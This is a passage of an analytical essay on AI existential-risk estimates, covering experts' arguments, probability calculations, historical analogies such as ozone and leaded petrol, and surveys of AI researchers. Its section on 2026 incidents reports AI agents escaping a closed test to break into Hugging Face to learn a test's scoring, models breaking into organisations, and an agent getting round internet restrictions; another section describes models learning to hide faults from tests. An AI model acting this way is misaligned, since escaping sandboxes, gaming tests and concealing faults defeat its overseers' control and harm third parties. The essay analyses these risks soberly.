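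Shah's own reason was that developers would see problems in advance and fix them, since nobody wants to build AI that works against its makers. He put the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at about 90%, even without extra work by people who focus on the long-term future. If AI advanced in a sudden jump, however, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though he stressed that he was very unsure. These figures imply that he gave such a jump a probability of at most 14%, since 14% of 70% is about 10%, his total for catastrophe. Most of his optimism therefore depends on gradual progress, which the first and fifth premises also require.

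Adam Gleave, another of the four, thought there was about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believed. The economist Robin Hanson expected human-level AI to take centuries. That now looks like a poor forecast, given that AI companies are using AI to develop the next generation of models. He also thought safety work would achieve little until researchers had a concrete design to examine. That view has held up better, and Amodei gives much the same reason for thinking a pause in 2023 would have made little sense.

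Christiano listed several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape disaster. The problem might not exist, a little effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems, and any one of these would be enough. He estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve that loss.

He supported that figure partly with a weak argument. He reasoned that few things can each destroy a tenth of the future's value, or there would be no value left. But twenty separate dangers of that size would still leave 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the argument hardly rules out AI as one of them. He also said he would worry more if a system behaved well until it saw an opportunity and then turned on its developers, without causing a catastrophe. His 50% estimate of November 2026, seven years later, measures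 something different, but he has clearly become more worried.

### How the probabilities multiply

Both sides can make the other's argument look unlikely by counting its steps. If each of the six premises has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all six are true is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%.

Christiano's saving throws give the opposite impression. If three of them each have an even chance of working, the chance that all three fail is only one in eight. Neither calculation is reliable, because the steps are not independent. For example, an AI system that conceals its faults would make them harder to notice, trace and fix. And a failed premise or saving throw doesn't always end in catastrophe.

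A better calculation follows AI development over time. Suppose that it consists of thirty large steps, and that each has a 1% chance of a failure that nobody can reverse. The chance of surviving all thirty is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%.

If people learn enough from each step to reduce the risk of the next by a tenth, the second step carries a risk of 0.9%, the third 0.81%, and so on, and the chance of survival rises to about 91%. But if AI's abilities grow faster than people learn to control them, and the risk rises by a tenth at each step, the chance falls to 18%.

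| Number of steps | Risk stays at 1% | Risk falls by a tenth each step | Risk rises by a tenth each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| 20 | 82% | 92% | 56% |
| 30 | 74% | 91% | 18% |

After ten steps the three cases still look fairly similar, so someone living through one could not easily tell which it was. By the thirtieth step they are very different. Learning at this rate also limits the total risk, since even an endless series of steps would leave a 90% chance of survival.

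However, learning from a step cannot reduce the risk of that step. If the first step carried a 5% risk instead of 1%, the chance of surviving thirty steps with the same rate of learning would be only 62%. Expecting society to muddle through therefore requires believing that the early risks are already low, which is part of what people dispute.

### Ozone, lead and nuclear weapons

Optimists usually support the six premises with history, and the protection of the ozone layer is their best case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States restricted their use in spray cans within a few years. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole in the layer was opening over Antarctica every spring. Governments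 agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later, and every country eventually joined it. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

All six premises held, but the circumstances were favourable. The damage grew over decades, and a few companies made most of the gases and could switch to substitutes. The gases also behaved the same whether or not anybody was measuring them. Even so, people nearly missed the hole. An American satellite had also recorded the low ozone values, but its software flagged them as probable errors. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, Gates (2026) lists the ozone agreements, nuclear inspections and international aviation rules as models for a global AI organisation. An AI treaty would lack most of the advantages that the Montreal Protocol had.

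Leaded petrol took far longer to fix, although the warning came almost immediately. American companies began selling it in 1923, and by the end of 1924 some of the workers who made the additive had hallucinated and died. Sales stopped for about a year and then resumed. Lead was known to be poisonous in large doses, but the industry paid for most of the research on the small doses the public was breathing, which for decades found little to worry about. The United States began to phase the fuel out in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

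People noticed the harm from leaded gasoline early and had a fix, but they took most of a century to establish the wider danger and act on it everywhere. Society got through the delay because lead from cars increases only as people drive more, and it doesn't copy itself or get better at avoiding regulators. The children it harmed never fully recovered, so the outcome was acceptable only in the sense that humanity carried on.

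Nuclear weapons test the sixth premise. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers on a Soviet submarine under pressure from American warships considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and by several accounts one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, talked the captain out of it. The two governments set up a hotline the next year. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.

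In 2023 Gates credited the nuclear non-proliferation regime with preventing all-out war. It probably helped, but its main purpose is to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons, and it could not have helped Petrov decide whether the missile warning on his screen was real. Governments were able to learn from these close calls because none of them led to nuclear war. If Petrov had decided differently and war had followed, people would not now cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example of successful learning.

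### Why survival so far is weak evidence

People have been predicting disaster from AI for years, and it has not happened. Optimists often treat this as evidence for their view, and it is, but only very slightly. Suppose an optimist had given a 0.1% chance to an existential catastrophe by now, and a pessimist had given 1%. The optimist expected the world to survive with a probability of 99.9% and the pessimist with 99%, so survival changes the odds between them to

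new odds = old odds × (0.999 / 0.99) ≈ old odds × 1.009.

Society's survival so far shifts the odds between the optimist and the pessimist by less than 1%. An observer who first thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the optimist a 50.2% chance. The past few years were a weak test because most people who worry about AI expected the danger to come from systems that did not yet exist. Survival would be strong evidence only against someone who was highly confident that a disaster would have happened by now.

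A longer record of avoiding disaster is stronger evidence that the risk is low. By 2026 the United States and Russia, previously the Soviet Union, had faced each other with nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the risk of all-out war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for that long would have been 46%, compared with 93% if the risk had been 0.1%. The absence of such a war therefore favours the 0.1% figure by about two to one. Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone able to examine the record must live in a world where the war didn't happen.

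Smaller incidents are more informative because people survive to record them. If the pessimist had given a 60% chance to a serious attack by AI agents before the end of 2026, and the optimist 20%, an attack would triple the odds that the pessimist is right. But an optimist who holds the first premise also expects harms to appear in small forms, and might have said 60% as well. The attack alone would then not help us judge which of them was right. How well people dealt with it afterwards would be a better test.

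### Faults that stay hidden

The second premise, that people notice harms, may not hold if AI systems learn to conceal them. A model might have 100 bad tendencies, of which tests can detect 80. Its developers train it until the tests detect only 8 of those 80, but half of the other 72 remain and have only become harder to detect. The tests now detect 90% fewer bad tendencies, although the model still has 64 of the original 100. A developer who trusted the tests would release it with far too much confidence.

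According to Shah's summary of his interview, Christiano thought the main disagreement between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and ordinary AI researchers was probably about trial and error. The researchers expected to try many things until something worked, while the institute thought this would produce only solutions that appeared to work. Both sides can cite the same falling number of faults as evidence for their view.

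Karnofsky suggested remedies such as training AI watchdogs to argue as persuasively as possible that other AI systems are dangerous, while people thoroughly check a random sample of those arguments. He also suggested that developers could try to provoke bad behaviour before release, or train models on their internal states as well as their answers. He admitted that training on internal states might simply teach a model to disguise them, though he thought doing so might be too difficult for systems at roughly human level.

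Karnofsky also thought the AI of early 2023 had a promising design, because developers trained it mainly to predict human writing and made little use of rewards for success. He guessed that this would change for the worse, and it has. Developers now rely much more on rewards, which Christiano blames for cheating and concealment.

Shah expected researchers to understand more of what happens inside AI systems as the systems improve. He thought a system ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts that people recognise, and that people could rely on systems they already trusted to oversee anything beyond that. This works only if the trusted systems deserve that trust, because a hidden fault in one could spread to every system it later approves.

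The contest between hiding and detecting may never end. Gates expected this with fake videos, where each new detection method would be followed by a new way around it. A society can live with such a contest, but not so easily if losing a single round means losing control for good.

### Institutions that move too slowly

The harm a society suffers before it reacts depends on how fast the harm grows as well as how fast the society responds. If a new law takes two years, a harm that doubles every year will be four times as large by the time the law is in place, and one that doubles every four months will be 64 times as large. A legislature that copes well with one technology could therefore fail with another whose harms grow faster.

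Gates changed his mind largely because of how fast AI is spreading. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, a reprint of his August 2026 essay, he calls analogies with past innovations "misleading" because people have never dealt with a technology that spreads so quickly or that can think and move like a human. Three years earlier he had compared AI's effect on work to that of the personal computer. Now he points out that Americans moved from farms to offices over several generations, and that the new jobs needed the human mental skills that AI may replace.

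Gates estimates that governments will need years to build the institutions he wants, and he doubts that they can do it. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States carried out its largest reorganisation of government since the Second World War just to improve national security, and AI will affect almost every department. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, quotes him as saying, "There is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era." He is still optimistic about medicine, farming and education, but he no longer expects society to achieve those benefits by adapting old laws as problems come up.

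Optimists reply that AI will speed up the response too. Software companies can use it to find security flaws before criminals do, and officials can use it to draft and test rules. Gates made this argument in 2023. He is less sure now, because the security experts he knows report that attackers are gaining abilities faster than defenders can fix the weaknesses. Defenders may catch up, but the fifth premise holds only if they do so before the damage is too great.

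Shah also argued that developers would slow down for their own sake. A company that hurries gains a little more influence over the future but slightly raises the risk of extinction, which he considered a bad trade for everyone. He said he would worry more if people disagreed about whether the risk was real, or if the winner of a race stood to gain much more. Both are now true, since Huang and Amodei disagree about the risk and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins.

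### A smooth transition that still displaces people

Some critics of the view that society will muddle through accept almost all of its assumptions. They think that even if AI improves gradually, early systems are fairly well behaved, and people contain every attempted takeover, AI could still displace humans within a few decades.

Their argument is about competition. People can copy and modify AI systems easily, and some of those systems, or the companies that own them, will push harder to expand than others. Suppose that 1% of the economy belongs to organisations that grow by 20% a year because they let nothing slow them down, while the rest grows by 10%. The fast-growing organisations will own half of everything after about 53 years. This could happen without an accident or an AI system disobeying anyone. People would own and decide less each year, until they depended on the goodwill of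 these organisations, which had succeeded by having little of it.

Gates describes something similar beginning in the labour market. When one company replaces workers with robots and lowers its prices, its competitors have to follow or lose their customers, and new companies will do it if the old ones refuse. Everybody can see the harm and its cause, so the second and third premises hold, but no company can fix it alone. He therefore proposes that governments tax robots and the use of AI, and that society reserve some jobs, such as caring for people with dementia, for humans. He admits he doesn't yet know who would choose the jobs, or how trade would work between countries with different rules.

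The usual reply is that people, and AI systems that share their values, would foresee this while they still held most of the power. A tax or a limit on ownership could remove the advantage of putting growth above everything else. In the example, the majority would have decades to act, or about five years if AI made the whole economy run ten times faster.

Another reply is that nobody can plan for changes this large. An observer of the first steam engines in 1712 might have foreseen their use in ships and mills, but not trade unions, suburbs or climate change, and a detailed plan could have done more harm than good. An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous competitor forever would itself be dangerous. These are good reasons to distrust a comprehensive plan, and Lindblom would have agreed with them, but they don't make the unplanned outcome any safer.

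### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued in March 2023 about how to act given such ignorance. Cowen wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody could predict the effects of AI, just as nobody could predict those of the printing press. He considered extinction one distant possibility among many and thought detailed arguments for it deserved little weight. He also believed that the long period of relative stability familiar to Americans was ending anyway, and that rivals would build AI if the United States did not. He concluded that people should go ahead with AI.

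Alexander replied within days that Cowen had committed what he called the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to conclude that everything will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. He argued that if astronomers saw a huge alien spaceship approaching the earth, the situation would be about as uncertain as possible, and nobody would find the uncertainty reassuring.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make a probability small, but it doesn't make one large either. Cowen can fairly answer that a long chain of speculation about AI shouldn't persuade anybody on its own, but that isn't enough to justify his recommendation to go ahead. His points about rivals and the end of stability give it some support, since they concern what would happen if the United States held back. His point about unpredictability applies equally to every option, so it gives no reason to prefer going ahead.

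Lindblom also started from the fact that nobody can foresee the consequences of a policy, but he drew the more careful conclusion that a policymaker who expects to be wrong should take steps that are easy to correct. On that principle, uncertainty is a good reason to release a model to a few users who can return to the old one, but not to connect a model to systems that nobody could later switch off.

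### The incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 were the first serious test of these premises. AI agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to Pringle, OpenAI first explained that two models had escaped from a closed test and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. In a fuller account on 26 August, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

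People therefore noticed the harm within days, but the victim raised the alarm before the developer knew it was responsible. Finding the cause took longer, and the first explanation needed correcting within six weeks. This was far faster than with leaded petrol. Whether it was fast enough depends on what a more capable swarm could do in six weeks.

Other incidents took longer to become public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI's agents probed American government websites during the summer, according to the Associated Press, but the company did not disclose this until September. Outsiders could not have corrected anything in the meantime because they did not know about either incident.

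The companies responded by pausing some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had stopped its outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions again, this time to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

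On 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved its plan to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised. The next day President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court.

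An optimist can read this as the best kind of muddling through. The harms were small compared with what people fear, nobody died, and within three months the companies had investigated, stopped work, and given up the income from a new model. Few industries have reacted so quickly to accidents that left most of the public unharmed. The September incident was also much milder than the July one, as one would expect if the safeguards were improving.

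A pessimist would point out that the agent found a way out even though OpenAI had just spent two months trying to prevent such things and its developers had every reason to succeed. The pessimist could add that OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what to publish and when to start again, and that each pause put it at a greater disadvantage as its competitors carried on.

The recurrence favors the pessimist on the fourth premise, at least for now, because fixing one escape route evidently did not fix the tendency to look for others. The shelved model supports the optimist on the second premise, since the company caught the fault in its own tests before it reached the public. None of these events could test the sixth premise. Hugging Face recovered, but an incident from which nobody could recover would look the same at first if the agents tried to hide it.

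The accord is the weakest part of the response. A company that honours it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and can leave whenever staying becomes too expensive. By November Amodei was asking for legal limits on the speed of AI development, although his company had signed the accord less than two months earlier.

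## What surveys of experts show

Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. He and the researchers were answering different questions, so their views may be much closer than their estimates are.

### Matching a remark to a survey question

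A leader's figure can be compared with a survey's only if both concern the same event, period and conditions. Who answered the survey also matters.

The 2023 survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Amodei gave a 25% chance to an event he did not define, which may well be broader. If it is, his estimate for the survey's event would be 25% or lower.

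Comparisons of survey estimates also need to match deadlines and conditions, as comparisons between leaders did. If a survey question sets no condition like Christiano's, a respondent has to average over futures in which people handle AI carefully and futures in which they don't.

The last step is to look at all the answers, because the median hides how far apart they are. The mean answer to the 2023 question was 16.2%, more than three times the median. The less worried half gave at most 5% each, so the other half must have averaged at least

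(16.2 − 0.5 × 5) / 0.5 ≈ 27%.

Even without any adjustment for the wider event, then, Amodei's 25% is an ordinary answer for the more worried half of his profession.

### Four wordings in one survey

The 2023 figures come from AI Impacts, the group that had interviewed Shah and Christiano four years earlier. It has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, it collected 20,066 addresses of people who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). About 15% of those it reached took part.

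All respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Most then received one of three more direct questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction (one of five outcomes) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
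| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet the people who were asked about it gave higher figures. Naming a particular route to disaster probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The first and second rows are even harder to reconcile. An extremely bad outcome includes extinction, and respondents were told to assume that very capable machines exist, so the first row should have the higher mean. Its mean is instead little more than half that of the second. People seem to assign a lower probability to the worst outcome when they have to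 divide 100% among five outcomes.

There is no single figure for what AI researchers believed in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, the median estimate was 5% or 10% and the mean ranged from 9% to 19%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines in January 2024 that reduced these results to a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, and quotes a respondent who regretted taking part because the questions were so vague.

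The wording matters at least as much for questions about timing. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Researchers who named the year when they expected the chance to reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied it was 34 years away.

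About 33% of the researchers who answered the survey shared Musk's combination of views. Of all respondents, 68% were net optimists, and 48% of those optimists saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome (see the opening section).

Even so, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 55% of respondents attributed concern about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Some of them must have thought that the danger is real but that the public worries about it for bad reasons.

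### The fourth survey and the "10%" claim

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. The fullest account of the results is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

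The median answer to the general question about extinction or similar disempowerment had risen to 10%, and the mean to 18.3%. Across the three direct questions, which 1,489 people answered, 51% gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled in fourteen months, from 5% to 10%, but few researchers need to have changed their minds, because most respondents give round numbers. In 2023, about 47% of the answers to the three direct questions were 10% or higher, so the median fell among the many answers of 5%. By December 2024 that share was 51%, and the median fell among the many answers of 10%. A shift of about one respondent in twenty doubled the median, while the mean for the general question rose by only two percentage points.

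The same bunching helps explain the often-repeated claim that the median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10%. In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* that over 700 researchers had taken part in a survey the year before, and that half of them put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. The survey had 738 respondents, but only 162 answered the question about losing control, which had a median of 10%. The 149 who answered the general question had a median of 5%. In 2023, too, only one of the direct wordings produced a median of 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

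A person who quotes 10% today could be referring to the 2022 or 2023 question about control, or to the general question from December 2024. All of these questions cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and nobody knows how respondents divided their 10% between the two. It would be accurate to say that in December 2024, the median respondent among AI researchers gave a 10% chance to extinction or a comparable, permanent loss of human power.

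The newest of these answers also predate the agent attacks of 2026 by a year and a half. Researchers already expected faster progress than before, having moved their forecast for machines that can do every task from 2047 to 2042, and for machines that can do every occupation from 2116 to 2098.

Their views on the speed of AI progress had changed little. AI Impacts asked which pace of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 39% chose a faster pace and 35% a slower one. In December 2024 it was 34% each, though the share who wanted "much slower" progress had grown from 5% to 9%. In a newer survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026), more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have hardened after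 that summer's incidents, but part of the difference could come from the question, because supporting a slowdown as a policy is different from saying which pace would make one most optimistic.

### What researchers worry about when nobody mentions extinction

Most researchers worry more about other risks than about extinction. In the fourth survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% thought the same of AI manipulating public opinion. The shares were lower for two scenarios closer to those in this debate, at 43% for a powerful AI whose badly set goals cause a catastrophe and 46% for one that reduces people's role in decisions. Portfolio also mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main worry, in which only 3% named existential risk.

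The 3% and the 10% are compatible, although critics sometimes use the first to dismiss the second. A person can think a house fire is 5% likely and still spend more time worrying about the mortgage. The open question measures what is on people's minds, while the direct question requires a number for something they may never have considered. Answers to the direct question are probably less stable, which would explain why they change so much with the wording.

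Survey questions that don't ask for probabilities also produce odd results. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is less than the 58% of respondents in 2023 who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, even though "plausible" sounds like a weaker claim. In another poll, 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up, and 17% were pessimistic. Many of the optimists could also have given extinction a 5% or 10% chance if asked.

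### Who is asked and who answers

In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe that poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with their own from 2012 and 2013. They asked a question with five possible outcomes, which AI Impacts later adopted. Respondents gave existential catastrophe a mean chance of 18%, though the four groups of experts gave very different answers.

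| Group | Invited | Answered | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on general AI | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 6% |

The most worried groups were also the keenest to reply. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so those participants knew who was writing to them. If everybody invited had answered, and the silent members of each group agreed with those who spoke up, the overall mean would have been

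(111 × 24 + 88 × 18 + 100 × 8 + 250 × 6) / 549 ≈ 12%.

Differences in response rates therefore account for about a third of the published 18%. The choice of groups also matters. When AI Impacts put nearly the same question to ordinary AI authors in 2023, the mean was 9%, slightly above what the two technical groups had said a decade earlier, though only half the published figure.

AI Impacts avoids the worst of this by inviting everybody who published at the same venues, whatever their interests. But nine in ten of the people it invited in 2024 did not answer. Suppose that only 30% of them would have given at least 10%, compared with 51% of those who replied. The share among all the invited would then be

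0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 30% ≈ 32%.

If the majority who didn't reply were more worried than the respondents, the share would be above 51% instead. Grace (2024) shared the 2023 results on a forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, and one reader argued that researchers who don't care about AI risk may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts took steps to prevent this and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates in 2023. This makes bias from the traits it could look up less likely, but among people with the same traits, the worried ones may still have replied more often.

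Bias could also be in the opposite direction. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the fourth survey, because their employers publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. These people may expect powerful AI sooner, which can make them more hopeful or more afraid.

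A study at Harvard shows how strong self-selection can be. In March 2026 Soares gave a talk there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience answered the general question from the 2023 survey before and after the talk. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 57%. The talk raised the mean by about 6 points, but the audience's mean beforehand was already 34 points above that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

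Factors other than who chose to attend also contributed to that gap. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which would raise most answers. They also offered seven answer ranges, of which only one was below 5% and five were above 20%. People with no firm opinion may have taken the middle range, 40–60%, for a moderate answer. More than two years had also passed.

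Another of their questions used the same one-sentence statement on extinction from 2023 as earlier polls, so comparing the results shows the effect of the audience more clearly. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, more than 50 points below the talk's audience, though the two groups were at the same university and were asked within two years of each other.

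The same caution applies to interviews with insiders. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published conversations with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda at no less than 10%, a figure he called absurdly high. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative, according to smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviews show the reasons people give for their views and that some of those closest to the work are very worried, but they can't show how many are.

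### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed 111 AI experts to try to explain such differences, and found the two sets of beliefs about AI as a tool and as an agent. He used a language model to search 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers for their main objections to worrying about AI, then turned these into nine statements for respondents to agree or disagree with. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and a tenth were safety researchers.

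Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible. Someone who thinks the risk is 3% may find public talk of 20% exaggerated and still consider a 3% risk worth working on.

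Field also tested how well his respondents knew the arguments. One step in the case for disaster described at the start is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to stay switched on and gather resources. He found that 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and a third knew as little about the alignment problem itself. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that explaining them clearly would be a good way to start communicating about safety.

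That might be true, but worry could equally come first and lead people to read about safety. His sample also includes safety researchers, who know the terms from their jobs and would account for some of the pattern. The experts had gaps in their knowledge of their own field too, since 41% were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, an established machine learning tool.

The Harvard audience's answers partly test whether knowing the arguments makes people more worried. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave no higher estimates than people who didn't. Afterwards, those with little previous knowledge had raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two had lowered theirs and none had raised them. Hearing the arguments for the first time evidently makes people more worried, at least on the same evening. These data show no sign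 that knowing them for longer does, but the audience had chosen to hear Soares, so it probably included few people who had found the arguments unconvincing.

### The public and chief executives

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. As Portfolio notes, the Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. Pew found its experts largely through AI conferences. People who choose a career in AI are more likely than others to think well of it, but they also know more about it, so the gap reflects both bias and knowledge, and the poll cannot show how much of each.

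The 56% of experts who expected a positive effect may still see serious danger. Pew asked about one country over twenty years, and someone can expect a positive effect overall while also seeing a 10% chance of catastrophe. Members of the public who didn't expect a positive effect don't necessarily fear extinction, since a person who expects only unemployment and fake videos would also decline to call the effect positive.

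In June 2023 Yale's school of management polled 119 chief executives, mostly from outside the AI industry, at one of its summits. The poll made headlines because 42% said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The other 58% said this could never happen. Because "could" only concerns possibility, an executive who put the chance at one in a thousand could truthfully have given the same answer as one who put it at one in two. The summit took place two weeks after Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others had signed the statement on extinction, when the idea was unusually prominent. The poll is evidence that many business leaders took the idea seriously that month, but it gives no probabilities to compare with anyone's P(doom).

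### Where the leaders stand

The three direct questions from December 2024 are the best comparison for the leaders' figures, because they were put to a broad sample and concern an event similar to an existential catastrophe. The last column below uses each figure as stated.

| Person | Stated figure | Main difference from the survey's questions | Place among the 1,489 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
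| LeCun | Effectively zero | None stated | Bottom of the range |
| Musk | 10–20% | Only the end of humanity | Between the middle and the top quarter |
| Hinton, 2024 | 10–20% | Only extinction, within 30 years | Between the middle and the top quarter |
| Amodei | 25% | Undefined, possibly wider event | Edge of the top quarter |
| Christiano | About 50% | Takeover, if people take no particular care | Within the top quarter |
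| Yudkowsky | Near certainty | If somebody builds superintelligence with current methods | Top of the range |

Musk's and Amodei's estimates are much more typical of experts than their reputations suggest. About half of the survey's respondents put the chance of the bad outcome it described at 10% or more, and a quarter gave a figure at least as high as Amodei's. If Amodei's estimate covers a wider range of bad outcomes than the survey question did, his view is closer to the middle of the responses than this comparison implies.

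Low estimates like LeCun's are more common than the attention given to high ones might suggest. In 2023, about 42% of researchers surveyed put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. Most of them were probably less certain than he is, since nearly two-thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome. Huang's estimate of zero can't be compared with these answers because it applies only to 2030.

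Yudkowsky is a clear outlier. At most about 13% of respondents could have answered 95% or higher, because a larger share would have pushed the mean above the reported 18.2%, and the real share is probably much smaller. Part of the gap arises because his estimate assumes that superintelligence is built, while researchers who think nobody will build it soon could give a low number. Christiano's 50% is also high for this group, but his condition resembles the one Kestin and Soares gave their audience, whose median answer before the talk was also 50%.

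Hinton is the hardest to place, since he would presumably go higher for the survey's wider event. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If that risk continued at the same rate for three decades, the total would be

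1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%,

which is above his earlier range and inside the survey's top quarter. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

Hinton had already moved his earlier figure towards other people's views, and some researchers in the survey may have moved theirs towards his after reading it in the news. The median researcher's 10% may therefore not be fully independent support for his range.

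## What scored forecasts show

AI researchers who answer a survey lose nothing by being wrong, and skill at building AI doesn't make a person good at predicting its effects. Forecasting tournaments address both problems by asking about events whose outcomes will become known and scoring everyone's answers. In the largest study of the subject, superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in such tournaments) gave a median estimate below 0.5 per cent for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

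### How to score a probability

The commonest measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Suppose one person gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 70%.

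| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
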